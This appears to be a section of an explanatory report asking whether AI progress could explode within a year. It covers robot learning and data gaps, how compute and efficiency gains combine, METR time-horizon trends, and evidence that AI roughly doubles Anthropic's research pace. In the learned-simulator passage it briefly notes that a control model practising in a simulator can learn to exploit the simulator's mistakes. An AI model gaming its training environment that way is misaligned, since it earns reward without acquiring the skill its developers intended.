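The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a different case for learning from the physical world. *Beyond Language Modeling*, which he co-wrote with Tong and colleagues, calls text "a lossy compression of reality" that leaves out much of the world's physics, geometry and causality. On this view, an AI system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted differently. The system can then plan by testing actions in the model before taking them. Video is the obvious training data for a world model because it shows how things move.

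Tong's team tested the idea on navigation. Their model took four frames from a robot's camera and an instruction to move, and predicted the next view. To plan a route, a program tried 120 sequences of moves and kept those whose predicted final view looked most like the goal. The routes improved more when the team added 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data than when it doubled the navigation data. In another experiment, the model did nearly as well when navigation data made up only about 1% of the training mix as when it made up much more. The model had evidently learned a good deal from ordinary video about how a scene changes as a camera moves through it.

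This supports LeCun's view that video teaches things that navigation examples alone do not. But the same study gives little evidence that this knowledge improves a model's other abilities, because adding video barely changed how well it predicted text. AI has advanced rapidly in mathematics and programming despite whatever text leaves out about the physical world, though lacking a world model is a much greater handicap for a robot.

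## Embodied training: robots, simulated worlds and the limits of real time

People who expect embodied training, in robots or simulated worlds, to matter for an intelligence explosion make two separate claims. One is that AI can't become generally intelligent without learning through a body. The other is that an explosion needs robots to build chips, power plants and laboratories.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

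The best argument for giving AI a body is that acting teaches cause and effect in a way that reading doesn't. A robot that pushes a glass too hard can sense the result immediately. Generalist AI, a company that makes models for robots, argued in April 2026 that chatbots lack the intuition that comes from acting in a world where actions have consequences, so people have to guide them to prevent mistakes that can't be undone.

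An AI system that noticed trouble early and recovered from it would be very useful in a long research project. But Generalist AI's evidence comes from robots that regrasp dropped parts, so we can infer little from it about whether the same training would help a model plan an experiment.

Other evidence suggests that general ability can come before physical training. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems and puts general language models in first and second place, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The language models control a robot by writing code. Among 21 of them, those with higher scores on coding tests usually controlled robots better (rank correlation 0.81). The newest leaders do much better than their coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robot use. Physical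 training therefore probably helps with physical work, but the models did not need a body to become good at mathematics and programming.

A software explosion, if one is possible, depends on neither claim. All of its research happens inside computers, and it needs no new factories because it runs on a fixed stock of chips.

### How a robot model turns images into movement

The standard design is the vision-language-action model. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates its breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model that it had trained to produce robot movements directly. A typical model works in a loop:

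1. It converts the camera images into vectors and adds the instruction, such as "fold the towel", and the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. A language model processes all of this together, which lets it connect the word "towel" with the cloth on the table.
3. A smaller action network produces a short sequence of movements.
4. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

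π0.7, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, pairs a language model of 4 billion parameters with an action network of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Generalist AI's newest model, GEN-1.5, issues commands 100 times a second. For a robot with two arms, each with seven joints and a gripper, that would be 1,600 numbers a second.

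Many action networks, including the one in *IronMind* (2026), use flow matching. During training, a program mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × movement

target direction = movement − noise

If a demonstrator moved the gripper 10 mm and the noise is 2 mm, the halfway mixture (t = 0.5) is 6 mm and the target is 8 mm. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. This helps when demonstrators disagree. If half of them reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a robot trained to reproduce their average movement would hit the cup. With flow matching, the starting noise determines which way the robot reaches.

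Most of the training data are demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the video and the position of every motor. People can also record demonstrations without a robot, using hand-held grippers or wearable sensors. Generalist AI pretrained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, on half a million hours of data from wearable devices and then needed only about one hour of robot data for each task.

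A robot can also learn from practice through reinforcement learning, which makes successful movements more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method to make an earlier model, π*0.6, faster and more reliable. Robots can practice the same way in simulation, where software calculates how objects move.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. That is plausible, since reading 15 trillion tokens at 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would take about 95,000 years. The largest robot data set Goldberg knew of held about one year of experience, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year.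 At one year of data per year, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

Companies have since collected data much faster. Generalist AI gave its earlier figures in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Dyna Robotics (2026), another robotics company, announced a dataset twice as large as GEN-1's.

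| Collection | Content | Length if played day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot data set in Goldberg's estimate, August 2025 | Remote-controlled robots | about 1 year |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | Physical tasks in homes and workplaces | 31 years |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | Mostly the same kind of data | 57 years |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | First-person video of people | 114 years |
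| YouTube | Video of all kinds | 35,000 years |
| Training data of a large vision-language model | Text and images | 100,000 years |

In late 2025 Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 59 years of data per year. At that rate, closing the 100,000-year gap would take about 1,700 years. If the largest collection instead grew tenfold every year from Dyna's million hours, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about three years.

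Simulation looks like the quickest way to get more data, because developers can run many simulated robots at once. Goldberg agrees that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, which depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

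Human video is plentiful, but Goldberg doubts that computers can recover precise finger movements from flat images any time soon. Newer projects reduce the problem by using head-mounted cameras and estimating the position of each hand. *EgoStudy* (2026) describes both human and robot movements as wrist motion and fingertip positions, so that one model can learn from both.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. Its robots combine learned models with conventional engineering, which makes them reliable enough to use before they have vast amounts of data. The drawback is that they learn mostly about handling packages.

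Nobody knows whether a general-purpose robot needs 100,000 years of data. It may need much less, because it starts from a model already trained on text and images. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot movements are so similar that much of a robot data set behaves like repeated data.

### How robot skill grows with data

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and fitted the results of each usable experiment to a formula:

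error rate = (A / D)^α + E

D is the number of demonstrations, and A, α and E are constants that differ between experiments. The median α was 0.217. At that value, if E is negligible, halving the error rate takes about 24 times as much data (2 to the power of 1/0.217). It takes 56 times the model size or 736 times the compute, though the compute figure comes from a single paper.

Robots have the most trouble with unfamiliar tasks. To halve the error, the median experiment needed about 6 times as much data on familiar tasks and about 460 times as much on unfamiliar ones. The second figure is fragile, since it drops to about 20 when Sartor and Thompson leave out experiments that fit the formula poorly. The best success rates in the experiments averaged 67%, and raising that to 99% would take about ten million times as much data at the median α. GEN-1 has since reached 99% on several simple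 tasks with far less data, so the formula overestimates the data needed for narrow tasks with good pretraining.

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places kept improving as they added new places and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, and a different object in each place, robots succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time at tasks such as pouring water and folding towels. Four people could collect enough data for two new tasks in one afternoon. However, each model learned only one task, and the researchers calculated that a near-perfect score at positioning a computer mouse would require demonstrations from 1,191 places.

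Newer studies use far more data, mostly first-person video of human hands. *EgoScale* (2026), from NVIDIA and two universities, trained a model on 20,854 hours of this video. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting movements by about the same amount. According to NVIDIA, the video training also raised success on real robots by 54%. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), an eightfold increase in data helped more than a fivefold increase in model size. Generalist AI found that model size still matters with enough data. On its much larger dataset, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving, while models with 7 billion continued.

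Many of these studies measure how well a model predicts movements, which can be misleading. In *EgoScale* this measure closely tracked success on real robots, but Lin's team found that it often did not. Dyna's results are more useful because they include success rates. Dyna trained one model on four amounts of human video and then on some robot data. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, average success on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. On average, each tenfold increase removed about a sixth of the failures. Another tenfold increase would bring success to about 61% if failures kept falling at that rate, or 64% if success kept rising by an average of 11 percentage points. Individual tasks can improve much more suddenly. The model never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but it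 succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

### Learned simulators

A learned world simulator predicts what a robot's cameras would see after a given movement. A control model can practise in the simulator by choosing movements. The simulator generates the next images after each movement, and a program rewards success. The simulator learns regularities from video, whereas conventional simulators calculate friction and contact from equations.

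*DreamDojo* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video. The video contains no motor commands, so the system infers a substitute for each action from the changes between frames. The developers then adapted the simulator to particular robots with a small amount of robot data. The simulator's fastest version generates about 11 frames a second, enough for a person to steer a simulated robot live.

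Simulators like this are already useful for testing. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the DreamDojo study, success rates in the simulator correlated at 0.995 with those on real robots, although the comparison covered only six versions of a control model. The humanoid robot maker 1X also reports close agreement between its simulator and real tests.

Training in a simulator is riskier than testing in one, because a control model that practises millions of times can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. World-action models avoid some of this risk by learning to predict video and movement together instead of practising in an imagined world. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lets a robot use what the model has learned about physics from video. Dyna's model has a similar design.

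Skills can also transfer from simulation to reality through a demonstration. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a real robot did a task after the model was shown a single demonstration recorded in a simulator, even though the model had never trained on simulated data. This worked for some short tasks, and it could make demonstrations cheaper to collect.

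Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from AI systems acting in simulated and real worlds could ease the shortage of training data. That is plausible for robots, but there is little reason yet to expect large gains elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues found that training on raw video barely improved a small model's text scores. An agent that acts may learn more than one that only watches, but it is not yet known whether it would get better at mathematics or programming.

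### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots can now be very reliable at a single, well-defined task. Generalist AI's GEN-1 model had an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the previous model and 19% for a version without pretraining. GEN-1 folded more than 200 boxes in a row, at about 12 seconds each. The company acknowledges that the model does not reach 99% on every task.

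Chinese manufacturers report similar results in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu separated pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for one type of product and one type of fabric. A robot from PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoid robots are "still at the learning stage" and can't run a whole production flow without people.

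Success rates fall in unfamiliar places. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, sent its robots into 30 homes they had never seen to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version without Figure's data on human behaviour managed 9%. The company plans to pay people a billion dollars over a year to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026).

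Robots also struggle with new tasks. On ten short tasks, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration and 83% after training on five minutes of data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports first signs that a model can recombine skills to do things it never practised, such as folding laundry with a new type of robot. But customers of the service described in the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) still upload their own data and adapt the model to each application.

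These figures come from the companies themselves, which choose the tasks. In Playground's broader comparison across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. On a set of especially hard tasks with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens.

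Playground calculates that within a year the best system would finish nine in ten of those tasks if progress continued at the pace since September, or about a quarter of them at the pace of the past two years. The faster projection depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

### What a fleet could learn in a year

Faster chips can shorten a programming experiment, but they don't make a towel fall or glue dry faster. One robot can get at most 8,760 hours of physical experience in a year, so a company can get more only by running many robots and combining their data.

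China aims to be able to deploy about 10,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2026. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day for a year, they would record 73 million hours, or about 8,300 years of experience, which is 8% of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Collecting all 100,000 years of experience in one year would take 120,000 robots.

Adding 73 million hours of robot work would raise success on Dyna's 14 tasks from 53% to between 66% and 74%, if each hour taught as much as an hour of Dyna's video and Dyna's trend continued. The robots might do better on tasks they practise, because they learn with their own bodies and find out whether each attempt worked. They would probably do worse on other tasks if most of the fleet repeated a few factory jobs. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that existing scaling laws don't directly describe a robot that keeps learning new skills from its work.

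A larger fleet also speeds up only some kinds of learning. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 attempts at folding a box before each update to its model. At 12 seconds per attempt, one robot would take over three hours, while 1,000 robots would take 12 seconds. But if each attempt means waiting three months for a batch of chips, a team can complete only four rounds a year, however many robots it has. Learned simulators avoid the wait for tasks they model accurately, but they run on chips that a company could otherwise use for AI research.

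### Robots as an industrial bottleneck

The case for robots is stronger in the longer run. Software improvements will eventually run out if the stock of chips is fixed, and more chips require mines, factories and power plants. Human labour limits how quickly these can grow, but robots that could do the work and build more robots would remove that limit. This is why the full industrial explosion described by Davidson and colleagues has the most room to grow. Robots could also run laboratory experiments around the clock, which matters more for medicine and materials than for AI software.

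None of this could happen on a large scale within twelve months. Working 20 hours a day at human speed, 10,000 robots would do the work of about 35,000 full-time employees. Today's factory robots mostly handle one repetitive task each. More robots would not remove the other delays in building a chip factory, such as waiting for specialised equipment. AI systems could direct human workers, so a shortage of robots would slow construction without stopping it. An earlier software explosion might quickly provide the control software that robots lack, but companies would still need time to manufacture the robots.

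## What the ingredients add up to in twelve months

Each ingredient adds something, but the total depends on whether the gains multiply, overlap or happen only once.

### How gains combine

Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply to give effective compute, but multiplying two steady yearly growth rates gives a faster steady rate, not a runaway.

The multiplication can also fail, because some methods pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

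capability = min(A, T) × T

A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000, but doubling A again adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. If T then doubles too, capability quadruples from 10,000 to 40,000.

The savings from making one part of training cheaper are limited by the cost of the other parts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a training run. Making one ten times cheaper cuts the total to 55% of the original, and making it free cuts the total only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. Progress would then come in "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI helps less with make up most of the cost.

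Gains overlap when two ingredients include the same improvement. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, and better data accounts for a factor of two within that. A forecaster who counts better data again as a separate ingredient will get a sixfold gain instead of a threefold one. Forecasters can easily double-count multimodal training in the same way if the better data include scientific papers that a developer has turned into images. They can also easily double-count reasoning methods, because the estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year already includes gains from every stage of training.

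Developers can improve a model by moving compute into reasoning training, but they can't repeat that gain without spending much more. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to the total budget only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it.

### The sum for one year

Cunningham and colleagues compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their training compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute, a year's progress is:

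points = 6.5 × ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

The world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which gives 7.8 points. A threefold gain in efficiency gives another 7.1, for a total of about 15. This estimate uses chip growth as a proxy for training compute because recent figures for training runs are scarce. The table also shows the total using the older fivefold trend in the largest runs.

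| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Points in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 3 times | 9.9 times | 15 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 18 |
| 3.3 times | 10 times | 33 times | 23 |
| 5 times | 10 times | 50 times | 25 |

Multimodal and embodied training don't get their own entries, because there is little evidence that either adds much to reasoning in text.

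The lowest total is closest to the measured pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace is slightly higher, at about 18 points a year, between the two models that fix the scale in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

This agreement is partly luck. Compute and efficiency were already growing quickly before 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that the index rose only about half as fast then as it has since. The threefold efficiency estimate also covers only pretraining, so the total of 15 leaves out the reasoning methods behind much of the recent progress.

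The figure of 6.5 may be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a comparison that doesn't fully separate the two will attribute some of the methods' gains to compute. If the figure were 4 points, the tenfold efficiency estimate would give 14 points a year, which also matches the measured pace. We therefore can't use the index to determine which efficiency estimate is right, but it does show that all the ingredients together have added about 15 points a year.

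### The check against time horizons

METR's time horizon provides a second check. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time in that update is about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

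Starting from a 40-hour horizon, these rates lead to quite different places after twelve months:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6 times | 145 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023; interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) | 275 hours (190 to 425) |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 times | 400 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 690 hours |

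By the end of 2027, the best models might complete half of the tasks that take a person one to four months. At the November rate, they would reach that success rate on tasks that take a full working year about 20 months from now.

The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months.

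The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. For its January estimates, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applied to the older set of tasks, and the November update added much longer ones.

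ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the November rate, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

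Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may have required little new ability. But growth did not slow down after horizons passed 30 minutes. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, which is also a doubling about every three and a half months.

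A larger doubt is how well the trend reflects performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

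### What five years of progress in one would take

A reasonable test of an intelligence explosion is whether five years of recent progress happen in one. Five years at 15 points a year is 75 points, which requires a roughly 100,000-fold rise in effective compute. New chips would provide a factor of 3.3. Better methods would have to provide the remaining factor of 29,000, so efficiency would have to double every three and a half weeks instead of every seven or eight months. If efficiency normally improves tenfold a year, five normal years would multiply effective compute by about 39 million, and the requirement would be even higher.

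Even a very generous combination of the ingredients falls short. Suppose that in one year a company gets ten times the training compute, ten times the efficiency, and a further factor of ten from another discovery as valuable as the switch to reasoning models. Effective compute would rise 1,000-fold, for a gain of 45 points. That would be three years of progress in one, but the rise in effective compute would still be only about a hundredth of what is required. The scenario also assumes that a major discovery arrives within the year.

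Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, nevertheless predicted in 2024 that algorithms alone could improve this much. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, argues that AI could bring five or more orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, in a year or less. He put the normal rate at half an order of magnitude a year, so this would be at least a decade of progress.

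The prediction depends entirely on AI doing the research. A leading company would replace a few hundred researchers with AI systems that do the work of perhaps 100 million people. Aschenbrenner expects this roughly million-fold increase in effort to speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold, mainly because the AI systems would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers have.

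If effort and pace follow a power law, those figures mean that each tenfold increase in effort raises the pace by only 47%, so the speed-up depends only weakly on the exact number of AI researchers. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that all the world's computing power could do the work of about 100 million people at GPT-5's level, and a single company has only a fraction of that computing power. With a tenth as many AI researchers, the same power law still gives almost a sevenfold speed-up.

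Whether AI can do the whole job matters much more. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that if AI automates 70% of the work, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. Even if the automated part took no time, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. He suggests that automating the last parts of the job might take an extra year or two, with early automated researchers in 2026 or 2027 and the tenfold speed-up by 2028.

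### Whether combined abilities could cross a threshold

Progress could also explode without a research loop if the ingredients together produced an ability that none of them provides alone. Error correction is a plausible candidate. Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, which comes to about 1.7%. If it learned to catch and repair nine out of ten of these mistakes, its horizon would rise to 400 hours. If it repaired 99 out of 100, its horizon would be 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

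Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially for a similar reason. They think a model that can plan and correct its errors well enough to finish a project of several weeks should also be able to manage one of several months. A reader of Todd's article objects that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead the development of a million-line program, because longer projects need different skills as well as fewer mistakes.

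Reasoning models are the best evidence that combinations can produce something new. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and for those the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

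That effect is large but well short of fivefold, and it was probably not general. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Several accelerating curves also fitted the other measures well, so the data don't rule out a further speed-up.

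Other opportunities for a sudden jump in AI progress have not produced one. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Companies did scale up reinforcement learning and complete several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

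In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked like a stronger candidate for the start of an acceleration. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, since the model cost about five times as much to use. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the one METR had measured since 2024, which suggests that Mythos did not start a lasting acceleration.

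Even if test scores rise smoothly, AI's usefulness could still jump at some threshold. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A system that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would transform the world, though its score on a test of breakthroughs might be only slightly above zero. High scores can also overstate usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index.

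The ability to do AI research is the threshold most likely to matter, because it would speed up most of the other ingredients too. AI may already be having some of this effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

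## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best public evidence on this question comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on well-specified tasks. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

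### METR's estimate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests the gap may arise because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

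METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the redactions cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the acceleration. Seeing the redacted evidence would not have settled every question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

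METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses that guess to work out AI's own contribution. A pace of 1.9 is the old pace plus 0.9, and AI gets the credit for 80% of the 0.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or about 1.7 times the old pace

The same calculation gives 1.3 if the starting figure is 1.4 instead of 1.9, and 2.4 if it is 2.8. However, the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the current acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the whole year was probably below 1.7.

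*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though whether the speed-up can reinforce itself is a separate question.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In its public risk report in August, it described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

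The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Anthropic will count progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In early November, Anthropic said in its share-offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

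The result surprised some informed observers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### From faster coding to faster progress

The companies publish their own measures, but these mostly count how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. In the best-known one, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development in August with only broad supervision. If staff stopped doing 26% of their old work and did the rest at the same speed, they would finish 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. OpenAI has published what its researchers spend on coding agents, which shows how heavily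 they use AI but not how much research they get for the money.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree, estimated what eight times the code means for research. Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, thinking and discussion:

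output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If AI helps only with code, output per researcher rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The answer barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. They can't be strict complements, like left and right shoes, because then even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code.

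Research also needs chips for experiments, and working faster doesn't give researchers more of them. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. The last row of the table extends Kwa's calculation and assumes that in a normal year training compute grows 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that AI speeds up only the efficiency gains.

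| Quantity | How to get it | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic's records | 8 |
| Output per researcher | 8 to the power 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Speed of research | 2.8 to the power 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Overall pace of progress | Efficiency improves 1.8 times as fast, compute grows as before | 1.4 |

An eightfold increase in code therefore means a 40% increase in the pace of progress. The gain could be smaller still if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and output per researcher in Kwa's more detailed model is then about twice the old level. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out AI's help with anything except code. Kwa's central estimate, allowing for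 such problems, is about 2.5 times.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from the doubled pace and estimating how much faster researchers must be working. At the growth rates in the table, two normal years of progress multiply effective compute by 98. New chips provide a factor of 3.3 in one year, so better methods must provide the remaining factor of about 30, which would normally take 3.1 years. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 years' worth of efficiency gains, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

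Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. In that case, research goes three times as fast only if labour becomes nine times as productive, so the range for labour is 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is a tenfold gain. That would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, which would be more valuable than hiring nine extra people per researcher because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

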